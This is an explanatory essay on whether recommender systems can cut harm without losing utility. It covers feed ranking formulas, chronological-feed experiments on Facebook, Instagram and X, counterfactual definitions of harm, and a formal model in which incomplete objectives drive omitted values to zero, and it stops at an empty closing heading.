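# Reducing harm without losing utility in recommender systems

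## How a recommender chooses, and what counts as harm and utility

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a typed query. Recommenders pick the posts in a social media feed, the video that plays next and the products on a shop's front page. They show people things they are glad to find, but also scams, abuse and false medical advice. The question is whether engineers can build a recommender that shows many useful items and few harmful ones, or whether any improvement in one respect makes the other worse.

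Answering this question requires a rough understanding of how recommenders work and some care with the words "harmful" and "useful", since people who argue about recommenders use each word to mean several different things.

### How a feed comes together

Companies keep many of the details secret, but the general design is known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same four stages across the large platforms.

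1. **Moderation.** Automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower place later on.
2. **Candidate generation.** A fast, cheap model cuts the remaining pool, which may hold millions of items, to about 500 that could plausibly interest this user. Where people follow accounts, many of the candidates are simply new posts from those accounts.
3. **Ranking.** A larger and slower model gives each candidate a score, and the system sorts by score.
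4. **Re-ranking.** The system adjusts the order by comparing the items with one another, which the ranking stage does not do.

Without the last stage, the top of a feed could fill up with posts about a single story that makes people angry. Platforms have a commercial reason to avoid this. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) explains that a feed with little variety may hold attention today but make the platform worse to use over the long run.

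X (2026) has published the code behind its "For You" feed, which draws candidate posts both from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. Before scoring the candidates, the system removes duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and posts containing words the user has muted. After selection, it removes spam, violence and gore. Antipov (2026) notes in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, his account of the code X released in August 2026, that posts with certain safety labels stay visible to an author's followers but are not recommended to anyone else.

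### The score

Ranking is where most of the choosing happens. For each candidate, a model trained on past behavior estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score(user, item) = Σ wₐ × P(a | user, item)

Here *a* runs over the possible actions, P(a | user, item) is the predicted probability of an action if the user sees the item, and wₐ is the weight on that action. Actions that signal disapproval get negative weights. Thorburn and colleagues add that no real platform uses only these terms, and that most formulas also include terms unrelated to the user's next click, such as a penalty for items that look like spam or low-quality news.

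The August release from X included working weights, so a post's score can be calculated. According to Antipov, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, while "not interested" had −43.2 and a report −234. If a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of copying the link (all probabilities here are invented), those actions add 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.09 to the score. A 0.1% chance of "not interested" subtracts about 0.043, nearly half of that total, and a 0.004% chance of a report subtracts about 0.009, which leaves a score of roughly 0.037.

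The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that a single report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to explain this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so with a modest weight it would barely affect the score. The weights also change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the public code, a user named Mick later listed "not interested" at −55.72 and a like at 0.708.

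Staff may set these weights by hand or let an algorithm search for the values that best serve some larger goal. The layout of the screen also matters because, as Thorburn and colleagues point out, a bigger "like" button attracts more likes, and each one then means less. Some platforms skip the explicit sum and train a neural network to output the score directly, but *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that designers must still assign a value to each kind of past behavior before the network can learn from it. Either way, the system needs a stated objective, meaning the quantity or rule by which it scores and orders items. This need leads Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, to suspect that nobody can build a system that avoids "bad" without also defining "good".

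### Engagement and retention

Engagement is what users do with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. Retention is whether they keep returning to the platform over weeks or months, which companies usually track by counting daily or monthly active users. The scoring formula is built almost entirely from engagement, even though the people who run platforms care more about retention.

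Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that executives would give up a substantial amount of engagement for more daily users. Their systems still predict clicks, mostly because clicks are what the data contain. A click happens within seconds and can be attributed to one post. Whether someone opens the app next month depends on thousands of posts and many other factors, so no one can observe a single post's contribution, only infer it from experiments.

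Those experiments are hard to run. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with participants from seven large platforms, who had no agreed method for finding the weights that maximize retention. Testing weights properly takes many large, long-running trials, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations. Ordinary usage data are far more plentiful, but they mix up the effect of the feed with differences between the people reading it. The participants did share a rule of thumb that actions involving time, effort or intent (a long comment, a bookmark, a decision to follow someone) predict retention better than quick ones do. YouTube's experience is consistent with that rule. In 2012 it stopped maximizing clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention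 rose in the long run.

Engagement is a fairly good proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Cunningham estimates that ranking feeds by engagement rather than chronologically raises daily active users by 1% to 9%, and time spent by more. Predicted engagement may not account for all of these gains.

In such experiments, users with ranked feeds get the platform's full production system. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this system includes many terms besides engagement.

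"Platforms maximize engagement" can therefore refer to several objectives. A company may set a goal for daily users, judge a team's changes over six to twelve months by comparison with users who never got them, and approve a new feature on one or two weeks of click data. It may also rank posts by predicted replies, and this is the only one of the four objectives that determines which post appears first.

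### What people do, endorse and benefit from

When a viewer watches a video about extreme dieting to the end, the ranking model counts that in the video's favor, but it may not be a good sign. Moehring and colleagues borrow a comparison with a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, assuming the guest wants more, when the guest had been hoping to eat better. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg described a similar pattern at Facebook, where people engaged more with posts that came close to breaking the rules, even when they said afterwards that they disliked them.

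If asked the next morning, the viewer might say on reflection that they want fewer such videos. Platforms try to measure these considered preferences through surveys ("Is this post worth your time?") and through controls for hiding topics or accounts. Few people answer surveys, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. Considered preferences may be a better guide than clicks, but the ranking formula uses only a rough estimate of them.

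Viewers can also endorse content that is bad for them. A person with an eating disorder may sincerely want diet videos and get worse by watching them, and Stray and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, for a platform to override that wish. In Cunningham's experience, people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", which is unsurprising, since someone who believes a false claim will think they have learned something.

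A recommendation can also affect people other than the user who receives it. In *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) stress that users, content providers and the system's operators can each get a different utility from the same recommendation, and that its effects extend to society more broadly. A video of a quiet beach may lead viewers to a good holiday but bring residents a summer of traffic. A false rumor about a vaccine can hurt people who never saw it, through those who did. Some of this harm has no single victim. Moehring and colleagues describe systemic harms as widespread, driven by feedback between the recommender and other actors, damaging to important rights or institutions, and difficult to reverse.

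Utility is the benefit a recommendation brings, so a claim about utility is incomplete unless it specifies who benefits and how the benefit was measured. For example, if a platform removes some abusive posts and people then spend 2% less time on it, engagement has fallen, but we can't tell from that alone whether utility has fallen, or for whom.

### Risk and harm

Risk is exposure to content that could do damage, while harm is damage that occurs. If a recommender shows a bogus cancer cure to ten thousand people, it exposes all of them to risk, but the harm falls on those who put off treatment and perhaps on their families. Audits, including the 151 in a review of the field, record what a system recommends, so they provide evidence about risk rather than harm.

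Milano and colleagues argue that risk also matters in itself, because exposing people to it can wrong them even if nothing bad follows, much as a doctor's negligence wrongs a patient who happens to recover.

Harm can also come from the total amount a person watches, even when no single item is objectionable. Someone who stays up until three in the morning watching pleasant videos loses sleep, and labeling or scoring each video separately would not detect that harm.

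### The Pareto frontier, and five posts

Some of the designs open to an engineer are inferior because another design offers more value with no more harm, or less harm with no less value. The remaining designs form the Pareto frontier, where an engineer can't improve one outcome without worsening the other.

A system on the frontier must give up some value to reduce harm, but a system inside it can reduce harm and raise value at once. For example, if a feed is cluttered with scams that no one enjoys, replacing a scam with a decent recipe does both. Cunningham shows that a more accurate classifier, the kind of model that estimates whether a post is spam or abuse, moves the frontier outward, allowing combinations of harm and value that were previously out of reach.

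For example, five posts have passed moderation and compete for two places in a feed. Each has a value score for the benefit to the viewer and a harm score for the expected damage from showing it, whether to the viewer or anyone else. The numbers are invented, and adding the scores across posts is a simplification.

| Post | Value | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0 |
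| E | 2 | 0 |

A system that ranks by value alone picks A and B, for a total value of 18 and a total harm of 11.

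## The argument that avoiding the bad requires defining the good

Now suppose a system ranks the same five posts by harm alone. C, D and E all have a harm score of zero, so any two of them are an equally good choice by this measure, even though C and D would bring the viewer a total value of 10, C and E 8, and D and E only 6.

In a real feed, excluding harmful posts leaves far more choices open. If 475 of 500 candidate posts are harmless, there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose ten of them, and many of those selections would bore almost anyone.

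In their 2022 preprint, Stray and colleagues gave two examples of this gap. A news recommender should not promote false stories, but that rule does not help anyone choose among true stories or decide what public purpose the selection should serve. People who want social media companies to stop optimizing for engagement still have to say what the companies should optimize instead. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* similarly criticizes research on culture. Several studies have found that recommenders amplify some genres and creators and overlook others, but these studies give no guidance on what a proper selection would be.

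Stray and colleagues cautiously concluded that avoiding the bad without defining the good "may not be possible". That sentence does not appear in the 2024 journal version, where they make the more limited claims that designers must eventually choose some objective or trusted signal, and that no method of ethics is entirely neutral about values.

The original sentence could be a claim about logic, about engineering or about ethics, and it is not equally convincing as all three.

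### Logic, engineering and ethics

Avoiding harm does not logically require defining the good if harm means only the damage that comes from seeing something. A feed with no posts shows nobody anything harmful, and an engineer can build one without any idea of what a good post is. But a resident might miss a flood warning because the feed is empty. If a missed benefit like this counts as a harm, then avoiding harm does require a view of the good.

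The engineering version of the argument starts from the fact that a ranking system needs a number to sort by. Predicted harm can be that number, and "show the posts with the least predicted harm" is a complete instruction. It may also avoid the ties in the five-post example, because real classifiers give each post a probability of being harmful, and two posts rarely get exactly the same one. A post with a 0.01% chance of breaking the rules would rank above a post with a 0.02% chance.

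Such tiny differences have almost nothing to do with what anyone wants to see. A photo of a cloud would rank above a report on a hospital closure, because the report might be wrong. Engineers can therefore run a recommender on a definition of the bad alone, but its recommendations will probably be dull.

Stray and colleagues describe a cleverer way to start from the bad, which Milli and colleagues used on Twitter to estimate how much value each user action indicates. They treated a press of the "see less often" button as a reliable sign that a user did not value a tweet. Few people press that button, so the researchers built a statistical model of how it relates to viewing, liking, sharing and other actions (a user has to view a tweet before sharing it, for example), and used the model to infer the value of all the common actions.

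This method orders posts by a negative signal, but it does not refute the engineering claim, because it works only if the posts people value are the ones they don't ask to see less of. Whoever adopts the method has therefore made an unstated assumption about the good. A forgettable joke and an article that persuades someone to see a doctor may draw equally few such requests, even if people value the article more.

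The claim that avoiding the bad requires defining the good is mostly right as a claim about ethics. Anyone who calls a bogus cancer cure harmful must think that health matters. Stray and colleagues make much the same point when they explain why they write about values rather than harms. A recommender does harm when it works against something people value, so the choice between the two words can be a matter of convention.

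Some labels require more contentious judgments. Almost everyone values health, but people disagree about where offensive speech becomes hate speech. Stray and colleagues note that every definition has undesirable side effects. The raters who label posts for training classifiers often disagree too, so it is hard to measure how accurate a classifier is. A company that filters hate speech has to decide how much free expression to give up for safety.

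Still, rejecting a post takes fewer values than ranking it against others. Someone who thinks that health matters can reject the bogus cure without having an opinion on whether a cooking video should come before a local news report. The ethical version of the argument shows that anyone who filters content relies on some values, but it doesn't show that they need a full account of the good before they start.

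The remaining, more modest claim is that for a recommender to be useful as well as safe, someone has to supply a way of ranking the harmless items. Several replies would each let designers avoid choosing that ranking method themselves.

### Shared evils and filters

One reply is that people agree more readily on what is bad than on what is good. Users who disagree about what an ideal feed looks like may all want a feed free of fraud and death threats. If so, a company or regulator can act on the harms users agree on and leave the disputed questions alone.

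European law largely follows this approach. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess certain risks every year: the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, and manipulation that affects public health, children, civic debate, elections or security. As Stray and colleagues point out, such a framework deals only with potential harms, so a platform could comply fully and still recommend nothing worthwhile.

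It is harder to agree on what is good than on what is harmful. Stray and colleagues drew on earlier compilations and a workshop of about 40 people to list about 30 values that matter for recommenders, including privacy, entertainment, civic engagement and awe. They did not try to rank these values.

But people agree about evils less than they seem to, because they may accept the same word and apply it to different posts. For example, free expression is a fundamental right, so a filter that is too strict can cause the kind of "damage to fundamental rights" that the law requires platforms to prevent. Even if everyone agreed on every post, that would settle only what to remove.

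One reply is that engineers can add a filter to whatever ranking they already have. In the five-post example, a filter that removes anything with a harm score above 5 removes A, so B and C fill the two places, for a total value of 14 and a total harm of 3. A stricter filter that also removes B leaves C and D, with a total value of 10 and no harm. Neither filter requires a new definition of the good.

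Filters can also make a large difference to real feeds. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports on an experiment that ran for several months during the 2020 US election. The researchers cut about 70% of the content from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation in the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. They found no measurable effects on attitudes, perhaps because the average user already saw little of this content. The experiment shows that a company can greatly reduce one kind of risk without redesigning its feed, although it doesn't show that anyone was better off.

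The filter reply still relies on something else to rank the remaining posts. In the example, C took the empty place because the system already had value scores. If the system had ranked by predicted comments, and people liked to argue under E, E might have taken that place instead. A system that filters posts and ranks the rest by engagement is still using engagement as its definition of the good.

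Filtering harmful posts also leaves the original incentive in place. In *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024) describe a platform whose algorithm learns that controversial or even hateful posts attract comments, after which the company adds measures to limit them. The objective hasn't changed, so any hateful post that gets past those measures still receives a high score, and the company has to keep improving its filter.

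### Newest first

Perhaps a platform can avoid ranking posts by value. It could show people posts from the accounts they choose to follow, newest first, as Facebook and Twitter once did.

Recency is still a criterion, and it favors people who post often. Someone who posts forty times a day gets forty chances to be at the top, while a friend who posts once a week is easy to miss. Stray and colleagues cite spam and this bias towards recent posts as reasons why a chronological feed is a poor baseline. They add that it makes little sense for YouTube, Netflix, Spotify or Amazon, where no one would want a front page of whatever arrived last.

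A chronological feed might still do less harm in practice than a ranked one. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, explains that the researchers recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. They randomly gave each participant either the usual ranked feed or a chronological one. Academics and Meta employees ran the experiment together for three months.

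The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that the chronological feed on Facebook contained 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources but 43% less uncivil content. On Instagram, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 22.1%, and uncivil content did not fall. Political content increased on both platforms.

On Facebook, the chronological feed showed more untrustworthy content and less uncivil content. Untrustworthy content averaged 2.6% of the feed and rose by about 1.8 percentage points, while uncivil content averaged 3.2% and fell by about 1.4. Someone who worries mainly about false news should therefore prefer the ranked feed, and someone who worries mainly about abuse should prefer the chronological one. A designer can't say which is safer overall without deciding how bad each kind of content is, the sort of judgment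 the neutral default was meant to avoid.

One plausible reason for the rise in untrustworthy content is that removing the ranking also removed any penalties for low-quality news.

Participants with chronological feeds also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms each day than those with ranked feeds. Compared with the average monthly user in the US, the ranked group spent 73% more time and the chronological group 37% more. Some of that time went to other recommenders. Iyer reports that use of TikTok rose by 36%, or 2.19 hours over the whole study, and use of YouTube by 20%, or 5.63 hours. The risk figures cover only Facebook and Instagram, so they leave out anything harmful that people saw on TikTok or YouTube instead.

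Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, positions on issues, or affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other). Three months may have been too short for these to change. Participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, which may have influenced the posts that reached the chronological group.

### Turning the algorithm on and off

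Both groups in Guess and colleagues' trial were used to a ranked feed, so the trial could show only what happens when someone turns ranking off. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning ranking on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, 76% of the participants were using X's ranked feed and 24% its chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample contained 4,965 active users in the US.

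People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations. Their opinions on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky than people who stayed on the chronological feed.

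Switching the other way had no detectable effect on political opinions, and the drop in engagement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization, partisanship or well-being.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. The ranked feed had many more posts from political activists and entertainment accounts than the chronological feed, and fewer than half as many from news organizations. The table compares these shares with those from the 2020 trial. For Facebook and Instagram, the chronological figures come from applying the percentage changes to the average shares.

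| Platform | Type of content | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Facebook | Uncivil posts | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Instagram | Untrustworthy sources | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Instagram | Uncivil posts | 1.6% | No decrease |
| X | News organizations | 11.3% | 26.7% |
| X | Political activists | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| X | Entertainment accounts | 51.6% | 42.4% |

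It is harder to say whether any of the changes on X are harms. Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account, not by whether they were false or abusive. Some people would call a shift towards conservative opinions a harm, and others would welcome it. Showing fewer posts from news organizations may leave the public less informed, but users who came for entertainment might prefer it.

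The study also gives a reason to doubt that a chronological feed is neutral. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 9 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched, an increase of 60%. Anyone who returns to a chronological feed still sees posts from the accounts they followed because of the algorithm.

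This may explain why turning the algorithm off changed so little, both on X and in the 2020 trial. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were slightly older than the others, more likely to have been to college and more frequent users of X. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain some of the asymmetry.

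Other studies of Twitter and X also found that ranked and chronological feeds show people different things. Twitter kept a control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts on a chronological feed after it introduced ranking in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used those accounts as a baseline and found that ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Stray and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that ranking reduced people's consumption of more extreme political material. If that's right, returning to chronological order would have increased one of the risks people most often blame on algorithms.

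Users may hardly notice such differences. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) had people spend one week on each of the two X timelines. The news in their feeds changed quickly and substantially, but their opinions of what they saw mostly stayed the same.

The effect on engagement also varies. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated moving everyone to a chronological feed. This reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but engagement rose in about a third of the simulated months.

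### Letting users define the good

User preferences might provide a neutral standard if chronological order can't. On this view, a designer doesn't need a theory of the good, because the system learns what each person prefers and provides it.

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, describe the dominant account of recommenders in the research literature as a welfare-consequentialist justification. On this view, a system's merit depends on how well off people end up, and people are better off when they get what they prefer. They argue that this justification is defective because researchers have no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related.

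The justification works only if the system can infer a preference from a choice and satisfying that preference makes the person's life better. Either condition can fail. Some viewers watch the diet videos without wanting more, and others want them and get worse. Khosrowi and Beck contend that recommender research relies on outdated economic theories that gloss over such problems, despite decades of contrary work in philosophy and the behavioral sciences.

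Standard tests of recommenders have the same weakness. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), researchers usually score a system by its click-through rate, or by how many of its top suggestions match what users went on to choose. With either measure, researchers treat behavior as proof of satisfaction, so a system could score very well by predicting exactly which diet video a person with an eating disorder will open next.

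Surveys would fix some of this, but Stray and colleagues list reasons why even a sincere answer may be a poor guide. People can be uninformed, addicted or under pressure, they may have learned to expect little, or they may want something that isn't available.

Recommendations can also change users' preferences. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders can influence who their users are as well as what they do. The experiment on X is a modest example, since seven weeks of ranked posts changed which accounts people chose to follow. If a system helps create a preference and then satisfies it, the user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the system was good.

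Designers also have to combine many people's preferences. Economists do this with social welfare functions, which are rules for combining what everyone wants into a single number. Stray and colleagues consider these functions useful, but point out that someone still has to decide which outcomes people may express preferences about, whose preferences count, and which rights a majority can't override. For example, a parent, a teenager and an advertiser may each have clear preferences about the teenager's feed, but no formula can determine how much weight the advertiser's preferences should get.

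Preferences remain relevant despite these objections. Khosrowi and Beck call for a research program that would give recommenders a sound basis in welfare, and it is hard to imagine one that ignored what people want. A defender could also drop the appeal to welfare and argue that adults are entitled to choose what they watch, whether or not it is good for them.

This argument from autonomy is stronger in some ways, because it doesn't depend on any link between choice and well-being. But it supports systems that follow people's explicit instructions much more than it supports systems that guess from their clicks. According to Stray and colleagues, most recommender controls never attract more than a few percent of users. For everyone else, the company decides what counts as good through its default settings.

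### Recommenders for social good

Jannach and colleagues accept that someone has to define the good and think researchers should start doing so. They observe that work on "responsible" recommendation mostly aims to avoid harms such as misinformation, bias and loss of privacy. They want more systems whose main purpose is to benefit society.

Their example is a social media platform whose mission is to reduce polarization, so it balances content from different political viewpoints. The platform could still make money, and they suggest that balance might even help it stand out in the market, as it can for a newspaper.

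An ordinary platform with a filter might remove the same abusive posts as this one. But it would order the remaining harmless posts by expected engagement, while this platform orders them by what they add to a balanced feed.

But defining a good doesn't guarantee that people will get it. Stray and colleagues discuss a similar plan to make a news recommender more politically diverse. The plan assumes that people see too narrow a range of views and that seeing a wider range would make them more tolerant, but the evidence for both assumptions is mixed. A company could meet its target for diversity without making its users any less hostile to one another.

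The good may be easier to specify in narrower areas. Jannach and colleagues describe recommenders that suggest healthier recipes, send messages to people who are trying to quit smoking, or help amateur runners train for a marathon. Even then, designers have to choose what to aim for. A system that recommends university courses could favor those in which a student is likely to get high grades, but it might then keep suggesting easy ones. It could instead recommend courses that fill gaps in the student's knowledge, which would probably improve their education more but their grades less.

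Evidence that such systems work is also limited. Jannach and colleagues note that researchers have tested many of the marathon tools only on existing data, and have not tested some of the well-being systems with real users. It usually takes a long time to find out whether a student has learned more or a person has become healthier.

It is also not obvious that researchers should be the ones to choose the goals. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) objects that designers usually decide both how a system works and how to judge it, even when they have studied their users carefully. It proposes designing recommenders together with the people they affect.

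Stray and colleagues describe one case in which this happened. The recommender matched surplus food from supermarkets with volunteer drivers and local food banks. Representatives of the groups involved helped build it by telling the developers their priorities, which the developers used to define the ranking function. The participants had to agree only on how to rank one kind of decision, not on a general theory of the good. A social network makes many more kinds of decision and affects far more people. Stray and colleagues say that methods like this are not yet well developed for recommenders.

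## What formal models say about harm and incomplete objectives

To make a recommender less harmful, designers need a way to tell whether a recommendation caused harm. A viewer who feels worse after a video might have felt just as bad without it. Researchers have modeled this problem mathematically, along with what happens when a system optimizes an incomplete list of goals or treats clicks as a sign of value.

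### Harm as a comparison

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so a doctor who looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer either one.

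But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered on their own, so it costs 10% of all patients a life they would otherwise have kept. This 10% is the treatment's counterfactual harm. The general definition for an action *a* with outcome *y* is:

h(a, y) = E[max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}]

U is the person's utility function, ā is a default action such as giving no treatment, and y\* is the outcome the default would have produced. E is an average over the possible values of y\*, since nobody knows exactly what would have happened. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. Swapping the two utilities gives the definition of benefit.

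Richens and colleagues prove that the expected gain over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. This gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), so someone who maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. A designer who prefers the harmless treatment can subtract the expected harm again, multiplied by a chosen penalty. With a penalty of 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

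"Counterfactual Harm" also applies its definition to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. If the tradeoff in feeds is similar, a platform could avoid a lot of harm by accepting slightly less than the maximum utility, but a drug model can't show whether it is.

Applying the definition to a recommender requires choosing a default. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people watch a video about extreme dieting and 100 of them become ill. If the default is no recommendation, and 60 of the 100 would have found similar videos by searching and become ill anyway, the recommender harmed 40 people. If the default is a chronological feed that contains the same video, the harm is zero.

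Harm defined this way is also hard to measure, because nobody can both watch a video and not watch it. A randomized trial would show 80% survival under both treatments, without revealing how they differ. Similarly, an average effect of zero in a trial of a feed could mean that the feed affected no one, or that it helped and hurt equal numbers of people. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a causal model of how the feed affects people, although researchers can sometimes calculate an upper limit on the harm without one.

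Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's utility in the actual outcome is below the default.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The first condition separates harming people from failing to benefit them. For example, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Similarly, an empty feed that leaves a resident unaware of a flood does harm if residents rely on the feed for warnings. Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the right default, and they consider it an advantage that their definition shows where the disagreement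 is.

One objection to defining harm relative to a default action is that anyone who takes that action does no harm by definition. If the default is to follow medical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and prescribes a drug that causes a terrible allergic reaction has not harmed the patient under this definition. A platform could likewise avoid being counted as harmful by making its own standard feed the default.

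Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful. It is also too hard to compute for anything but simple causal models, and they could not have used it for a drug whose dose varies continuously.

### Whether a threshold is enough

Both definitions use a utility function, but a designer who only wants to rule out the worst outcomes can apply them with much less.

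The conditions in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* depend only on whether one utility is lower than another, so a designer can apply them with just a ranking of outcomes and a cutoff. The ranking can be partial. For example, a designer can judge that lost sleep and hurt feelings are each worse than having neither, without deciding which of the two is worse.

Harm can also be defined using only a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. An event does harm when it causes an unacceptable outcome and an alternative would have led to an acceptable one. Richens and colleagues subtract utilities, so they generally need numbers, but their medical example uses only 1 for survival and 0 for death. On a scale like that, expected harm is the probability of an unacceptable outcome that the default would have avoided. Designers can therefore define harm without ranking the acceptable outcomes,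 but they still have to decide where to set the threshold.

A threshold has the drawback of treating all unacceptable outcomes alike. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, because hitting a stationary car would have injured him more severely. They call this harm but not "strict" harm, since the alternative was worse. If both injuries are simply "unacceptable", that distinction disappears, and choosing the lesser injury doesn't count as an improvement. The same would be true of a recommender that replaced death threats with mild insults. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends the causal definition to cover how much harm an event causes.

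*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* simulates 250 people choosing where to go after work. It tests a recommender that suggests an outing only if the probability that the enjoyment will cover the cost of the trip meets a threshold. The paper compares each person's trip with the one they would have taken without the recommender.

| Rule | Worse off | Better off | Mean utility of a trip | Suggestions withheld |
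|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 39.7% | 43.8% | 0.089 | 33% |
| Probability of at least 30% | 31.4% | 50.4% | 0.214 | 56% |

The threshold both reduced harm and raised utility, because the ordinary ranking gave too little weight to the cost of travel. But when the required probability was 90% or more, the system withheld every suggestion, and the benefits were lost too. The travelers and their preferences were artificial, so the simulation shows only that it is possible to reduce harm and raise utility together.

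### Objectives that leave something out

Most recommenders optimize a list of measurable goals, and any such list is likely to omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when such omissions cause harm.

In one formal model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The attributes compete for a limited resource, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. The designer gives the system an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to increase that objective.

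One example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to no more than 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

The table shows one path the system could take, with starting values chosen for illustration and no attribute allowed to fall below zero.

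| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1. Total utility rises at first because the early trades add more utility than they remove. Lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the resource (49 − 36), enough to raise revenue from 1 to about 3.7. Later trades reduce total utility. Raising revenue from 6 to 7 also takes 13 units, and to free that many the system might have to cut diversity from 3.6 to zero.

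Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which an incomplete objective eventually pushes total utility below any given level. One condition is that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact.) The other is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both hold, the result doesn't depend on which attributes the designer left out or how the system optimizes.

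The theorem matters for anyone who hopes to make a recommender safe by penalizing a list of harms. In this invented example, a platform penalizes abuse but has not thought about lost sleep:

| Post | Predicted engagement | Abuse | Lost sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting argument | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Cliffhanger series | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Recipe | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If the system ranks by engagement alone, it shows the argument, which causes a total harm of 5. If it subtracts abuse from engagement, the scores become 5, 9 and 7, and it shows the series. Measured abuse falls to zero, but total harm rises to 6.

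The penalty would have reduced total harm from 5 to 2 if the series had caused only 2 units of lost sleep. A penalty's effect on total harm depends on what replaces the penalized post, and a platform that tracks only abuse can't measure that effect.

### When the theorem does not apply

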